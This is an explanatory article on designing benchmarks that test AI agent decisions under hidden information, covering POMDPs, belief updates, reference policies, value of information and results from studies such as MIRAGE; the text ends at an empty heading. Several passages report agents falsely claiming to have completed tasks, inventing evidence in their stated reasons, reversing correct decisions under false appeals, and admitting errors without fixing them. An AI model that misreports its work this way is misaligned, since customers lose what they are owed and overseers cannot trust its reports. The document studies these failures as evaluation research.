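# Benchmarks for agent decisions under hidden information and changing plans: how to design them and where they fail

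## What these benchmarks test, and how that differs from judging a conversation

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system carries out in a simulated or real setting, together with a procedure for scoring what it did. In benchmarks for decisions under hidden information, the system starts without a fact that determines the right action, and the right course of action depends on what it finds along the way. Customer service, website administration, software repair and card games all supply such tasks. The designers want to know whether the system looks for the missing fact and then acts on what it found.

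### One refund, part by part

For example, an online shop might let an AI system handle refund requests. A customer writes that her $80 coffee grinder never arrived. The shop's policy is to refund the money if the parcel did not reach the customer and to refuse if it did. The request, the policy and a criterion for success make up the *task*.

The *agent* is a language model together with its *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and step limits. A score always measures the two together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the shop's database and the customer. *Tools* are the commands the agent uses to act. One looks up the carrier's status for a parcel and returns a single word. Another opens the order log, which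 lists everything that happened to the parcel. Two more grant or refuse the refund.

The agent's first screen shows the customer's message and an account summary with four earlier refund claims this year. That summary is a *surface cue*, meaning information that is visible from the start and suggests an answer without deciding it. The right decision is to pay, because the last line of the order log reads "returned to warehouse, label unreadable". The agent sees that line only after opening the log.

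Each attempt leaves a *trajectory*, the full record of actions, observations and messages in order. A *grader* turns the trajectory, or its outcome, into a score. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the trajectory that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A *final-state check* is a grader's comparison of the environment at the end of an attempt with an expected state. In the refund example, the check passes if there is one payment of $80 on the order.

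### Two conversations about the same grinder

In the first of two invented attempts at the task, the agent thanks the customer for her patience and says it understands how annoying a missing parcel is. It looks up the carrier's status, which reads "delivered". It explains plainly that the carrier reports a delivery, that the shop refunds only parcels that never reached the buyer, and that she can appeal within 14 days. It offers a voucher. The customer replies that she is disappointed but appreciates the explanation, and the agent records a refusal.

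In the second attempt, the agent asks for the order number, which the customer has already given. It opens the log of the wrong order, apologises, asks again, and then opens the right one. It calls the refund tool and writes: "Parcel came back to us. $80 refunded." The customer replies that this took far too long.

Almost anyone who scores these as conversations will prefer the first. It is courteous and concise, and its argument is sound given what the agent had read. But it leaves the customer without $80 that the shop owes her. The mistake is an omission, and a reader who has only the transcript cannot catch it because the log's last line is not in it.

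Decision benchmarks test whether the agent did the right thing given the facts, including facts it failed to look up, whereas dialogue scoring measures how well the agent conducted the exchange. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) is a typical example of dialogue scoring. It used a language model as a grader, or *model judge*, to score each conversation from 1 to 5 on criteria that included consistency, graceful handling of changes, and naturalness. Its task-success criterion measured whether the agent had followed the procedure through to a clear end, so a wrongful refusal could count as a success.

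Scores for dialogue quality and for meeting requests can rank agents very differently. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) ran nine models through 2,620 dialogues, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. A model judge scored dialogue quality on five aspects and separately decided whether the agent had met each request. The two rankings correlated at only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on quality but second to last on requests met, at 56.3%.

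Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring rules. The judge is instructed to give full marks for efficiency to a dialogue with no tool calls, even where the task needed one, and full marks for consistency when the agent never reuses a fact from a tool. Efficiency and consistency make up 40% of the quality score. GPT-5.4-mini made 3.6 tool calls per dialogue, the fewest of the nine.

The two scores disagree most in one dialogue from the study. A user wanted to know about a Samsung phone, but the tool's list of brands broke off at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests and scored 0.925 on quality. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that the database was unreliable, answered from its own knowledge, and met all three requests according to the judge, but scored only 0.60 on quality. This case is less clear than the refund because the tool was broken and the success verdict also came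 from a model judge, which accepted an answer that no tool result supported. Gholami and colleagues decline to say which agent behaved correctly. Their 0.23 shows that the two scores measure different things, but it is weaker evidence about which one to trust.

Checking the final database state is more reliable than judging the conversation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks, where failure meant that the final database state was wrong. In the airline and retail tasks, between 45% and 48% of the failures ended with the agent claiming it had completed the job. Model judges were poor at spotting these false successes. Shown one false success and one real one, the best judge would pick out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges relied on confident closing language,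 which appears in both kinds of conversation.

A model judge can also mark down an agent that completes the task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two customer-service agents whose success rates, measured by the state of the database, differed by nine points. One model judge ranked the less successful agent higher because it penalised the other for a procedural habit that did not affect the database.

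Manners and procedure still matter, because a shop cares whether its customers feel insulted and may require an identity check before any money moves. In a refund task that Anthropic sketches, a model judges empathy and clear explanation, while separate checks cover the final state of the ticket and the refund, a list of required tool calls, and a limit of ten turns. The judge form in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) also separates task completion from communication quality, and has a separate flag for actions that the agent claimed without a matching tool call. Keeping the scores separate matters more than which ones a designer collects, because in an average, a high score for courtesy can offset a wrong refund.

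### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has six parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every way the world might be | Where the parcel is; what the database contains; what the customer knows and wants |
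| Actions | What the agent can do | Send a message, look up the status, open the log, refund, refuse |
| Observations | What the agent can see after an action | The status word, the log's text, the customer's reply |
| Transition rule | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | The refund tool adds a payment to the database; opening the log changes nothing |
| Observation rule | The probability of each observation, given the action and the state it leads to | The log shows what happened to the parcel; the status word is sometimes wrong |
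| Reward | The value of an action in a state | 1 at the end if the agent paid exactly when the parcel had not arrived, otherwise 0 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees observations but never the state itself. In the original model, reward can arrive at every step. In benchmarks for language models, it usually comes once, when the task is over, and the agent does not see it while working. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) sets the problem up this way.

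The model treats gathering information like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that, in general, every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. Asking the customer a question yields an answer but also uses up her patience. The agent therefore compares a lookup with a refund by how much each contributes to the expected reward.

A plan in the POMDP sense assigns an action to every situation the agent might find itself in. For a refund request, the plan could be to open the parcel's log, then refund if the parcel came back, refuse if the customer signed for it, or write to the carrier and check the log again if it stops halfway. A fixed sequence such as "open the log, then refund" is right for some parcels and wrong for others. No fixed sequence is right in every hidden state, so the agent has to choose its later steps after seeing the results of the earlier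 ones.

### Belief, and one update with numbers

Since the agent cannot see the state, it has to act on a *belief*, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states given its observations so far. Two states matter for the refund, "returned" and "arrived". If the shop knows from experience that 60% of customers who report a missing parcel are right, the starting belief is 0.60 for "returned" and 0.40 for "arrived".

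The agent looks up the carrier's status and reads "delivered". Some drivers scan a parcel before they ring the bell, so the word appears for 95% of the parcels that arrived and also for 20% of those that came back. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

- returned: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, and 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24
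- arrived: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, and 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

The polite agent stopped at this point. Refusing is now the better guess, but it is wrong in 24 cases out of 100. Opening the log removes the doubt. The line "returned to warehouse" never appears for a parcel that arrived, so the second product becomes zero and the belief in "returned" rises to 1. Opening the log first raises the expected reward from 0.76 to 1, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.24. An agent that remembered only the most likely state, "arrived", would have discarded the probability that shows the log is worth opening. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the most likely state as a general basis for action because the agent has to take its own uncertainty into account.

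Their general formula also covers actions that change the state:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, a is the action, o is the observation, T is the transition rule and O is the observation rule. The sum is over all states s that could have led to s′. In the refund case, a lookup doesn't move the parcel, so the sum equals the old belief.

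The same paper gives a small example of this calculation. A robot is in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third, and is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays put. It then does not see the goal, which is evidence that it is not in the third cell. Its belief for cells one, two and four changes from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

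Language-model agents seldom work this way. Kaelbling and colleagues assume an agent that knows the transition and observation rules. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, describe a setting closer to that of current agents, which are told the goal and the available actions in words and have to work out much of the rest. As *PABU* (2026) notes, a standard agent conditions each action on the whole text of the interaction so far. It doesn't keep a table of probabilities. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that a model can therefore act differently on two histories that imply the same belief, because their wording differs. For example, the refund would still be due if the log read "RTS, label illegible", so an agent that paid with one wording and refused with the other would not be acting on a belief about the parcel.

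### Where the information can be

In the refund task, the agent needs a tool to find the missing fact in the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) lists website back ends, large codebases and external databases as common examples of such hidden information, which agents explore by clicking, searching or running queries. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, some information is hidden only because the agent sees just the tab in focus (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026). Designers can also make the visible information misleading. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the first impression often suggests the wrong action.

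A benchmark can instead hide the rules of the environment. Fang and Ke built a navigation task in which the command "left" moves the robot right. In the shop, a refund tool might take amounts in cents without its description specifying the unit, so entering 80 would refund 80 cents. The agent can read every record correctly and still fail if it doesn't check what its action did.

The user is a third source of hidden information. A customer may know that a neighbour took the parcel in, but mention it only if the agent asks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer and gives it instructions that the agent never sees.

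Sometimes another player holds the fact and has reasons to conceal it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests whether models can infer an opponent's secret card in a form of poker, and a secret word in the party game The Chameleon. Similarly, if the grinder came from an independent seller who loses $80 when the refund goes through, the agent would have to consider that the seller might be concealing something. The agent can get the fact from a cooperative customer by asking, but with an opponent it has to reason from what the opponent does and what the opponent would have done if the facts had been different.

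### Two ways for a benchmark to be wrong

A refund score is useful only if the benchmark meets two conditions, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

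Suppose the designer writes fifty refund tasks. In every one the parcel arrived, so the agent should always refuse, and the final-state check requires only that no payment has gone out. An agent that does nothing then passes all fifty without opening a log. This is a failure of task validity. Zhu and colleagues found one in τ-bench, where an agent that returned empty responses passed tasks such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Task validity also fails when a capable agent fails a task because the log tool times out.

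Suppose the tasks are sound but the grader searches the agent's last message for the word "refunded". An agent that writes the word without calling the refund tool gets a *false pass*, a failed attempt graded as success. The opposite error is a *false fail*. It happens when an agent gives a customer the store credit she asked for, as the policy allows, but the grader accepts only a payment to her card. Anthropic reports a similar case in a flight-booking task, where Claude Opus 4.5 was graded as failing after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer.

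The designer can fix a grader that searches the last message for a word by having it check the database instead. This doesn't help with the fifty refusals, where the database is already in the right state, so the designer has to write new tasks.

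## Checking that the task cannot be solved without the hidden information

Before testing any model, a designer should measure how well some very simple agents score. These agents follow *reference policies*, which are simple or ideal ways of acting whose scores show what a benchmark demands. For example, an agent that does nothing passes the fifty refusal tasks and some of the tasks in τ-bench.

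Five reference policies cover most cases.

| Reference policy | In the refund tasks | What the gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | End without paying | |
| Guess from the surface cue | Refuse if the account shows many earlier claims, otherwise pay | What the first screen gives away |
| Follow the best plan fixed in advance | Open the log every time, then do what it implies | The benefit of looking at all |
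| Act on what is observed | Check the status word, and open the log only if doubt remains | The benefit of letting each result decide the next step |
| Act with full knowledge | Know where the parcel is without looking | What no agent can gain, because it must pay for facts or cannot find them |

An agent with a fixed plan decides before the task starts which observations to make and how many. Only its final decision depends on what it observes. If that decision were also fixed in advance, the agent would be guessing.

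If the fixed plan scores as well as the policy that acts on what it observes, the tasks test whether an agent looks for the hidden information, but not whether it changes its plan based on what it finds. If a policy that uses only the surface cue scores as well as one with full knowledge, the tasks don't test whether the agent looks for the information either.

### The tiger problem, step by step

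Kaelbling and colleagues explain policies with a problem small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It receives +10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 each time it listens. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In the original, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. Here, the episode ends when the agent opens a door, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

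Without a surface cue, an agent that guesses opens a door at random and earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. If the rules let the agent leave both doors closed, doing nothing earns 0, which is better than guessing.

For an agent that listens n times on average and then opens the right door with probability p, the expected reward is

10p − 100(1 − p) − n = 110p − 100 − n

The best fixed plan is to listen a set number of times and go with the majority. After five sounds, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are right:

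p = 0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.444 + 0.392 + 0.138 = 0.973

That gives 107.07 − 100 − 5 = 2.07. Listening once gives −7.50, three times gives 0.32, and seven times gives 1.67. An even number never beats the odd number below it, because the extra sound can at most produce a tie. Five is therefore the best fixed number of times to listen.

An agent that reacts to what it hears can do better. Each sound multiplies the odds for one side by 0.85/0.15, so a sound from the left cancels one from the right, and only the lead of one side over the other matters. The best policy is to listen until the lead reaches some number k. The agent then opens the right door with probability

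p = 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

Each sound increases the true side's lead by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. The lead averages k(2p − 1) at the end, so the agent listens k(2p − 1)/0.7 times on average.

| Stop at a lead of | Right door | Average number of sounds | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.00 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

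Guessing scores −45, the best fixed plan 2.07, the best adaptive plan 5.16 and full knowledge 10. The fixed plan, which always listens five times, scores 47.1 more than guessing. The adaptive plan gains another 3.1 by using the sounds to decide when to stop listening, and it opens a door after three sounds in 62% of episodes.

The last gap, 4.84, consists of 4.24 lost to listening and 0.60 lost to the remaining risk of opening the tiger's door. No agent can close it without knowing where the tiger is. An agent that averages 5 has almost solved the problem, although it earns only half as much as an agent with full knowledge would.

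These figures depend on details that a designer might change without much thought. In the repeating, discounted version, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should stop listening at a lead of two, because waiting longer also delays the next reward. Counting the opening as a step, stopping at a lead of two yields 1.08 per step, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best listening rule loses about 9.8 in a single episode, so an agent would score higher by walking away if the benchmark allowed it.

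The prompt can also change the model's objective. The tiger prompts in *Belief-State Engine* tell the model to maximise the expected *immediate* reward. With 85% accuracy and a lead of two, opening a door has an expected immediate reward of 6.68, while listening has a reward of −1. A model that follows the instruction exactly will therefore open the door and earn 3.99 on average in a single episode, when the best possible average is 5.16.

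### Reference policies for a coding agent and a phone helpline

Larger problems rarely allow exact answers, but in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) built a simulated coding agent for which they could compute the expected working time of any policy. The simulation has 46 reachable states and some hidden variables, and each move adds minutes of work.

| Policy | Minutes per task |
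|---|---|
| Treat the most likely hidden state as certain | 238.8 |
| Language model picks each move, quick judgement | 32.96 |
| Language model picks each move after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Computed table of moves, without tracking the hidden variables | 29.94 |
| Track a belief about the hidden variables | 27.9 |
| Full knowledge | 18.82 |

The model wastes 13 to 14 minutes per task compared with full knowledge, but only four to five compared with belief tracking. About two thirds of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from information that no available move reveals, rather than from the model's decisions. The policy that treats the most likely state as certain performs very badly because it gets stuck in loops.

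The model also did not fully use its own probability estimates when it chose actions. When Vatsa and Eiers asked it to estimate the probabilities and gave the estimates to a solver, following the resulting table took 29.94 minutes, the same as following a table built from the true probabilities. When the model chose actions itself, its choices matched the true-probability table in only 54% to 59% of states.

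The paper lists several limits. Claude wrote the world, including its probabilities, and the list of states was designed to contain everything a decision needs. The choices made after reasoning came from an older model than the estimates, so the measured gap between them may be too large. According to the paper, the experiment shows how a model handles a well-posed decision problem, but not how well anyone can pose one.

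The same paper includes a reference policy for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, a simulated customer has a phone with one or more faults, and the agent has to find them by asking the customer to check settings. Vatsa and Eiers wrote a controller without a language model that requests the checks in a fixed order and processes the replies with simple rules. Of 114 tasks about picture messages, the controller solved 90, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111.

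They then let Qwen handle the turns that the rules did not cover. Checking in a fixed order solved 102 tasks, a random order 97, and an order planned from updated beliefs 93. These tasks evidently reward an agent for making every check and fixing what it finds. Choosing the next check based on earlier answers brought no measurable gain, so a high score is poor evidence of that skill. The results might differ with real customers, since language models play the customers here and the authors note that the models may vary less than people do.

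### Surface cues that give the answer away

Suppose the account summary in the refund tasks points to the right decision in 90% of cases. An agent can then score 90% by following the summary, without opening a log. Making the summary misleading in 90% of cases doesn't fix this, because an agent can score 90% by doing the opposite of what the summary suggests. When there are two possible actions and a cue is right with probability q, an agent that relies only on the cue can score the larger of q and 1 − q, so the cue is useless only when q is 50%.

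An agent can learn to do the opposite of what its first impression suggests, either from other tasks in the same benchmark or from a general suspicion that test questions contain traps. Benchmarks in which the first impression is often wrong, such as the website tasks of Sakib and colleagues, therefore need a matching share of tasks in which it is right.

The designer has to balance the right answers within each value of a visible cue, because a cue that predicts the answer only 50% of the time overall can still leave the tasks solvable without the hidden information. Suppose half of 100 tasks show a suspicious account history, half show a clean one, and the right answer is always to refuse a refund. Refusing suspicious accounts and refunding clean ones would be right half the time, but an agent that always refuses would score 100%. A balanced set would have 25 refunds and 25 refusals for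 suspicious accounts, and the same for clean ones. The parcel's price, the customer's tone and the length of the message can also be cues. A simple way to look for combinations of cues that predict the answer is to train a classifier on the first screens of some tasks and test whether it beats chance on the rest.

Some benchmarks let the designer adjust how well an agent can do with only superficial checks. In *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents fill gaps in a schedule from lists of candidates. Some wrong candidates break a rule for the gap they would fill, such as a price limit. Others, called decoys, satisfy that rule but break one for the whole schedule, such as a total budget. Without decoys, an agent can solve the task by checking each gap separately.

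In the worked example, four of the five gaps have 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys. An agent that applies the local rules and then guesses faces 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations, only one of which is right, so it succeeds about 0.3% of the time. But the environment also has a tool that reports whether the whole schedule is valid. An agent with enough steps could use it to try the combinations one by one, so a designer should run that policy as well.

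*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of check automatically. It gives a model a long description of a person and tests whether the model's choices fit a trait that the task never names. In one task, the person described is vegan, and the model fills in a meal survey with three questions, each offering two plant-based and two meat dishes. The model passes only if all three choices are plant-based, so choosing at random passes with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%.

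For every candidate task, a program checks whether any decision made by a policy that ignores the content, such as always picking the first option, would pass. It also searches everything the agent can read for the name of the trait. Human reviewers then check, among other things, that the wrong options are plausible and that an agent could not rule them out just by minimising cost. The reviewers sent 1,957 of the 3,882 candidate tasks back for revision at least once.

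Unlike a policy that ignores the content, a model that reads the menu but ignores the description of the person could pass the vegan task far more than 12.5% of the time if it tends to choose chickpea curry. To measure this, a designer has to run the same model with the description removed or replaced with another person's. Huang and colleagues list such comparisons as future work for a related test of whether models can predict what particular people do.

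### What a fact is worth

The *value of information*, which Howard formulated in 1966, is the expected reward of the best policy with a piece of information minus that of the best policy without it. If the information removes all uncertainty, it is also called the value of clairvoyance. The UBC Wiki compares it to the most a bettor would pay a match fixer for the result. In the tiger problem, the value of knowing where the tiger is equals 10 − (−45) = 55 if the agent has to open a door, but only 10 − 0 = 10 if it may walk away.

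A fact has value only if it could change the decision. At the start of the refund case, the best decision is to pay, which is right 60% of the time, and the log is worth 0.40. Its value falls to 0.24 if the carrier's status is "delivered". After any other status, the parcel has almost certainly come back, so the log is worth only 0.04.

Designers can use the same calculation to check that their hidden facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. A solver computes how much worse a plan could be if it is made without knowing whether a given fact holds, which they call regret. Regret is similar to Howard's measure, but it considers the worst case and needs no probabilities. A value of 0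 means one plan is best either way, and 1 means every plan risks being impossible to carry out or equally bad.

Hidden information can be bad news and still have no value by this measure. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. But the best blend stays the same, so an agent loses nothing by not asking for the price.

Tang and colleagues pair facts that change the plan with "twins", which have the same form but leave the plan unchanged. In one routing task, the fact that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the plan, and its twin is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Four models uncovered between 39% and 52% of the facts that changed the plan, and between 32% and 41% of the twins. The models therefore seem to have asked about most things almost indiscriminately. Without the twins for comparison, the first pair of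 figures might have passed for moderately good questioning.

Some hidden facts matter only in combination. In the same routing task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a value of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For the return time of vehicle 1, the value instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007. Sounds in the tiger problem also matter only in combination if the agent may walk away. A single sound is worth nothing because opening a door after it is worth −6.5, so the agent would still leave. Yet listening until one side has been heard three more times than the other earns 5.16 on average. A designer who values each fact separately could wrongly discard facts that make a task interesting.

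### What looking costs

If a benchmark doesn't penalize looking up information, no policy will beat reading everything before deciding. To test whether an agent can judge when to look, the benchmark has to penalize lookups.

Suppose that in the refund case the agent can read the status word without penalty, but opening the log subtracts c from its score. An agent that always opens the log scores 1 − c, and one that never opens it scores 0.86. An agent that opens it only when the status word is "delivered", which happens half the time, scores 0.98 − c/2 on average. This selective policy is best when c is between 0.04 and 0.24. When c is lower, the agent should always open the log, and when c is higher, it should never open it, so a fixed plan is enough outside that range.

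In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent could pay to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. Before training, it found the option it would eventually choose, worth 93.29, within a few inspections. It still inspected all 14, paid 134 in total and finished at −40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, paid 27, chose the same option and finished at 66.29. One outcome can't prove that stopping was right, because a later option might have been far better. To judge that decision, a designer needs the expected value of continuing.

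Looking at information can also remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 small stories in which the agent may read records and then travel back in time to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe needs its dragon head on the van and has to go to the right gate. The agent can travel back and load the head itself, unless it has seen a photograph of the head still in the hall. Seeing that photograph cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The agent also needs to read the notice that names the gate, which does no harm.

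In 30 stories the agent should leave a particular record unread. In 15 it has to read one, and in the other 15 a record blocks a change but is worth reading anyway. Zhang computed the success rate of simple policies exactly:

| Policy | Should leave a record unread | Must read a record | Worth reading despite the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Read nothing | 66% | 50% | 51% |
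| Read everything | 40% | 51% | 76% |

No single reading habit, applied to every task, comes close to the best policy in all three groups. Under a control rule, where reading has no consequences, reading everything is as good as the best policy in every group. An ordinary benchmark where lookups carry no penalty resembles the control, so it can't distinguish an agent that chooses what to read from one that reads everything.

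Zhang's results for models show why the control is worth running. Claude Sonnet 5.5 played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. When reading could block a change, it read the harmful record in 56% of attempts and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best policy. Adding a note under every record, saying that reading it could make some changes impossible, cut the harmful reads to 1%. So the model could work out the consequence but usually didn't without the note.

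An agent also needs some idea of the odds before it can weigh a penalty against a benefit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) therefore estimates the starting probabilities from training data and puts them in the prompt. *Value of Information* (2026) similarly weighs the expected gain from a person's answer against the burden of asking. If a benchmark doesn't reveal the odds or the penalties, and gives the agent no way to learn them, it is unfair to judge the agent against the best computed policy.

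Even when an agent knows the cost, a good success rate doesn't prove that it stopped querying because of the evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that keep querying a source after judging its results useless, found that agents given a budget tended to stop when it ran out, whatever the evidence. Several models still matched or beat the success rate of an enforced stopping rule. A designer can expose this by keeping the budget fixed and changing how soon the source becomes useful, because an agent that responds to the evidence will then stop at a different time.

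### When nobody can compute the best policy

Most realistic tasks have no solver, but a designer can still run the same agent three times: with the hidden evidence blanked out, with the normal task, and with the evidence supplied in the first message. The invented figures below are for tasks with two equally common answers.

| Blanked out | Normal | Supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
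| 50% | 60% | 95% | The agent can decide correctly but seldom finds the evidence |
| 50% | 60% | 62% | The agent misuses the evidence, or the evidence does not settle the answer |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | Something still visible gives the answer away, or the model has seen the tasks before |

With the evidence blanked, an agent should score what the best guess would earn, which is 50% here, not zero. A blank log may also look odd enough to change the agent's behavior. Replacing it with the log of a parcel that calls for the opposite decision avoids this. An agent that relies on the log should then get nearly every task wrong.

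Tang and colleagues compared normal and supplied evidence on their planning tasks. When the four models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks. When the first message contained all the facts, the range fell to 5% to 28%. The best model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 with the facts supplied and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. These models could mostly plan, but failed because they didn't obtain the facts. The comparison is fair because the full message also includes the twins, so it doesn't reveal which facts matter.

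Giving the agent more than the hidden facts makes the result harder to interpret. On the 114 telecom tasks, Vatsa and Eiers gave Qwen the benchmark's own list of required actions, and its score rose from 31 to 106. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in following a thorough procedure rather than in the hidden faults. A general checklist with no information about the particular customer raised the score to 69, and adding ready-made wording for each message raised it to 99.

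Human scores help show how well anyone could do with the same observations, which these runs leave open. The people need the same tools, instructions and limits as the agent. Their score is a lower bound on what is possible, so an agent may exceed it. If careful people fail even when they can see the evidence, the task is probably ambiguous. If they succeed with the evidence blanked out, they can usually identify the cue that revealed the answer.

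Models can do part of this work more cheaply. In each of seven rounds, Zhang had fresh copies of Claude Opus 5.5 solve all 60 stories from the text alone. All 420 solutions agreed with the solver, though the copies' objections still led to corrections in the wording. But the same model had helped to draft the stories, so the copies could have missed assumptions they shared with the drafts. This is a good reason to have at least a few people try the tasks as well.

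## Hiding evidence and rules in the environment

In the refund task, the agent has to open one log and read one line. Designers can make the missing information harder to get in several ways, each of which tests a different ability. They can put the evidence on a page that nobody told the agent to open, which tests whether it looks further when the first screen seems sufficient. They can put it behind a chain of tools, where the log contains a warehouse reference, the reference opens a scan record, and the record shows who has the parcel. This tests whether the agent can keep track of intermediate results. They can also hide a rule, such as the fact that the refund tool takes amounts in cents, which the agent has to infer by trying something and watching the result.

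### Evidence on pages the agent must choose to open

MIRAGE, a benchmark by Sakib and colleagues first circulated as PATHWAYS, puts decisive evidence on pages the agent may never visit. Its 750 tasks use working copies of websites: 300 are about disputed orders in a shop's back office, 300 about suspicious edits to Wikipedia, and 150 about flagged posts on a forum modeled on Reddit. In each task, the agent immediately sees a surface layer that often suggests the wrong action, while the evidence that settles the case is in a hidden layer.

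In one shopping task, Diana Foster wants a refund because she received the wrong product. The ticket contains little more than her claim. Her order history shows 15 returns in 30 orders, which looks like abuse, but it also includes a note that every return was an exchange for another size, so the right action is to approve the refund.

Every task comes with a list of required pages: three or four articles for Wikipedia, five to ten pages for the shop, and two to six for the forum. The main measures follow the agent from the evidence to the decision:

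- *Investigation accuracy* is the share of required pages that the agent opened.
- *Reasoning accuracy* is a score from 0 to 1 that a model judge gives the agent's stated reasons, after comparing them with the facts and verdict the designers wrote down.
- *Decision accuracy* is 1 for the right action, 0.8 for an acceptable substitute and 0 for anything else.
- The *investigative hallucination rate* measures invented evidence. A program extracts numbers, names and page addresses from the agent's reasons and looks for them in the pages it opened and in the designers' facts.

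Sakib and colleagues tested eight models, all older than today's best. The table shows the models' results without hints, as investigation / reasoning / decision accuracy in percent.

| Model | Wikipedia | Shop | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 29 / 33 / 49 | 43 / 31 / 55 | 51 / 26 / 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 / 31 / 62 | 51 / 29 / 54 | 49 / 28 / 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30 / 35 / 55 | 33 / 39 / 32 | 54 / 34 / 60 |
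| Qwen-3 235B | 30 / 37 / 62 | 36 / 30 / 38 | 62 / 30 / 77 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 30 / 41 / 55 | 34 / 24 / 32 | 43 / 31 / 67 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 33 / 31 / 52 | 27 / 27 / 41 | 43 / 10 / 64 |
| Mistral Large | 30 / 43 / 41 | 39 / 35 / 43 | 45 / 32 / 73 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 30 / 43 / 55 | 39 / 35 / 34 | 45 / 19 / 44 |

Across 2,424 attempts, 12.6% contained invented facts. In the shop without hints, the rate ranged from 6% for Qwen-3 235B to 32% for GPT-5.1.

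In a second run, the prompts contained hints built from keywords in the correct solution, such as advice to check a user's actual comments. The average gains, in percentage points, were uneven:

| | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | +16.0 | +7.7 | +11.4 |
| Forum | +9.0 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| Wikipedia | +3.2 | +4.6 | 0.0 |

In the shop, the agents could evidently find more of the required pages than they did unprompted. With hints, their decisions also improved, and five of the eight models gained at least 15 points in decision accuracy. These gains may be overstated, because each hinted investigation score is the better of two prompt types, and a hint that contains words from the solution can reveal part of the answer as well as where to look.

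Sakib and colleagues also sent agents an appeal after some of the decisions. When the appeal was false and the decision correct, GPT overturned the decision in 60% of cases and Gemini in 52%. When the appeal was well-founded and the decision wrong, GPT, Gemini and Qwen-3 32B never fully corrected it, and Qwen-3 235B did in 11.1% of cases. Some agents admitted the mistake in the chat but didn't issue the refund or lift the ban.

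### How much MIRAGE's scores depend on the hidden evidence

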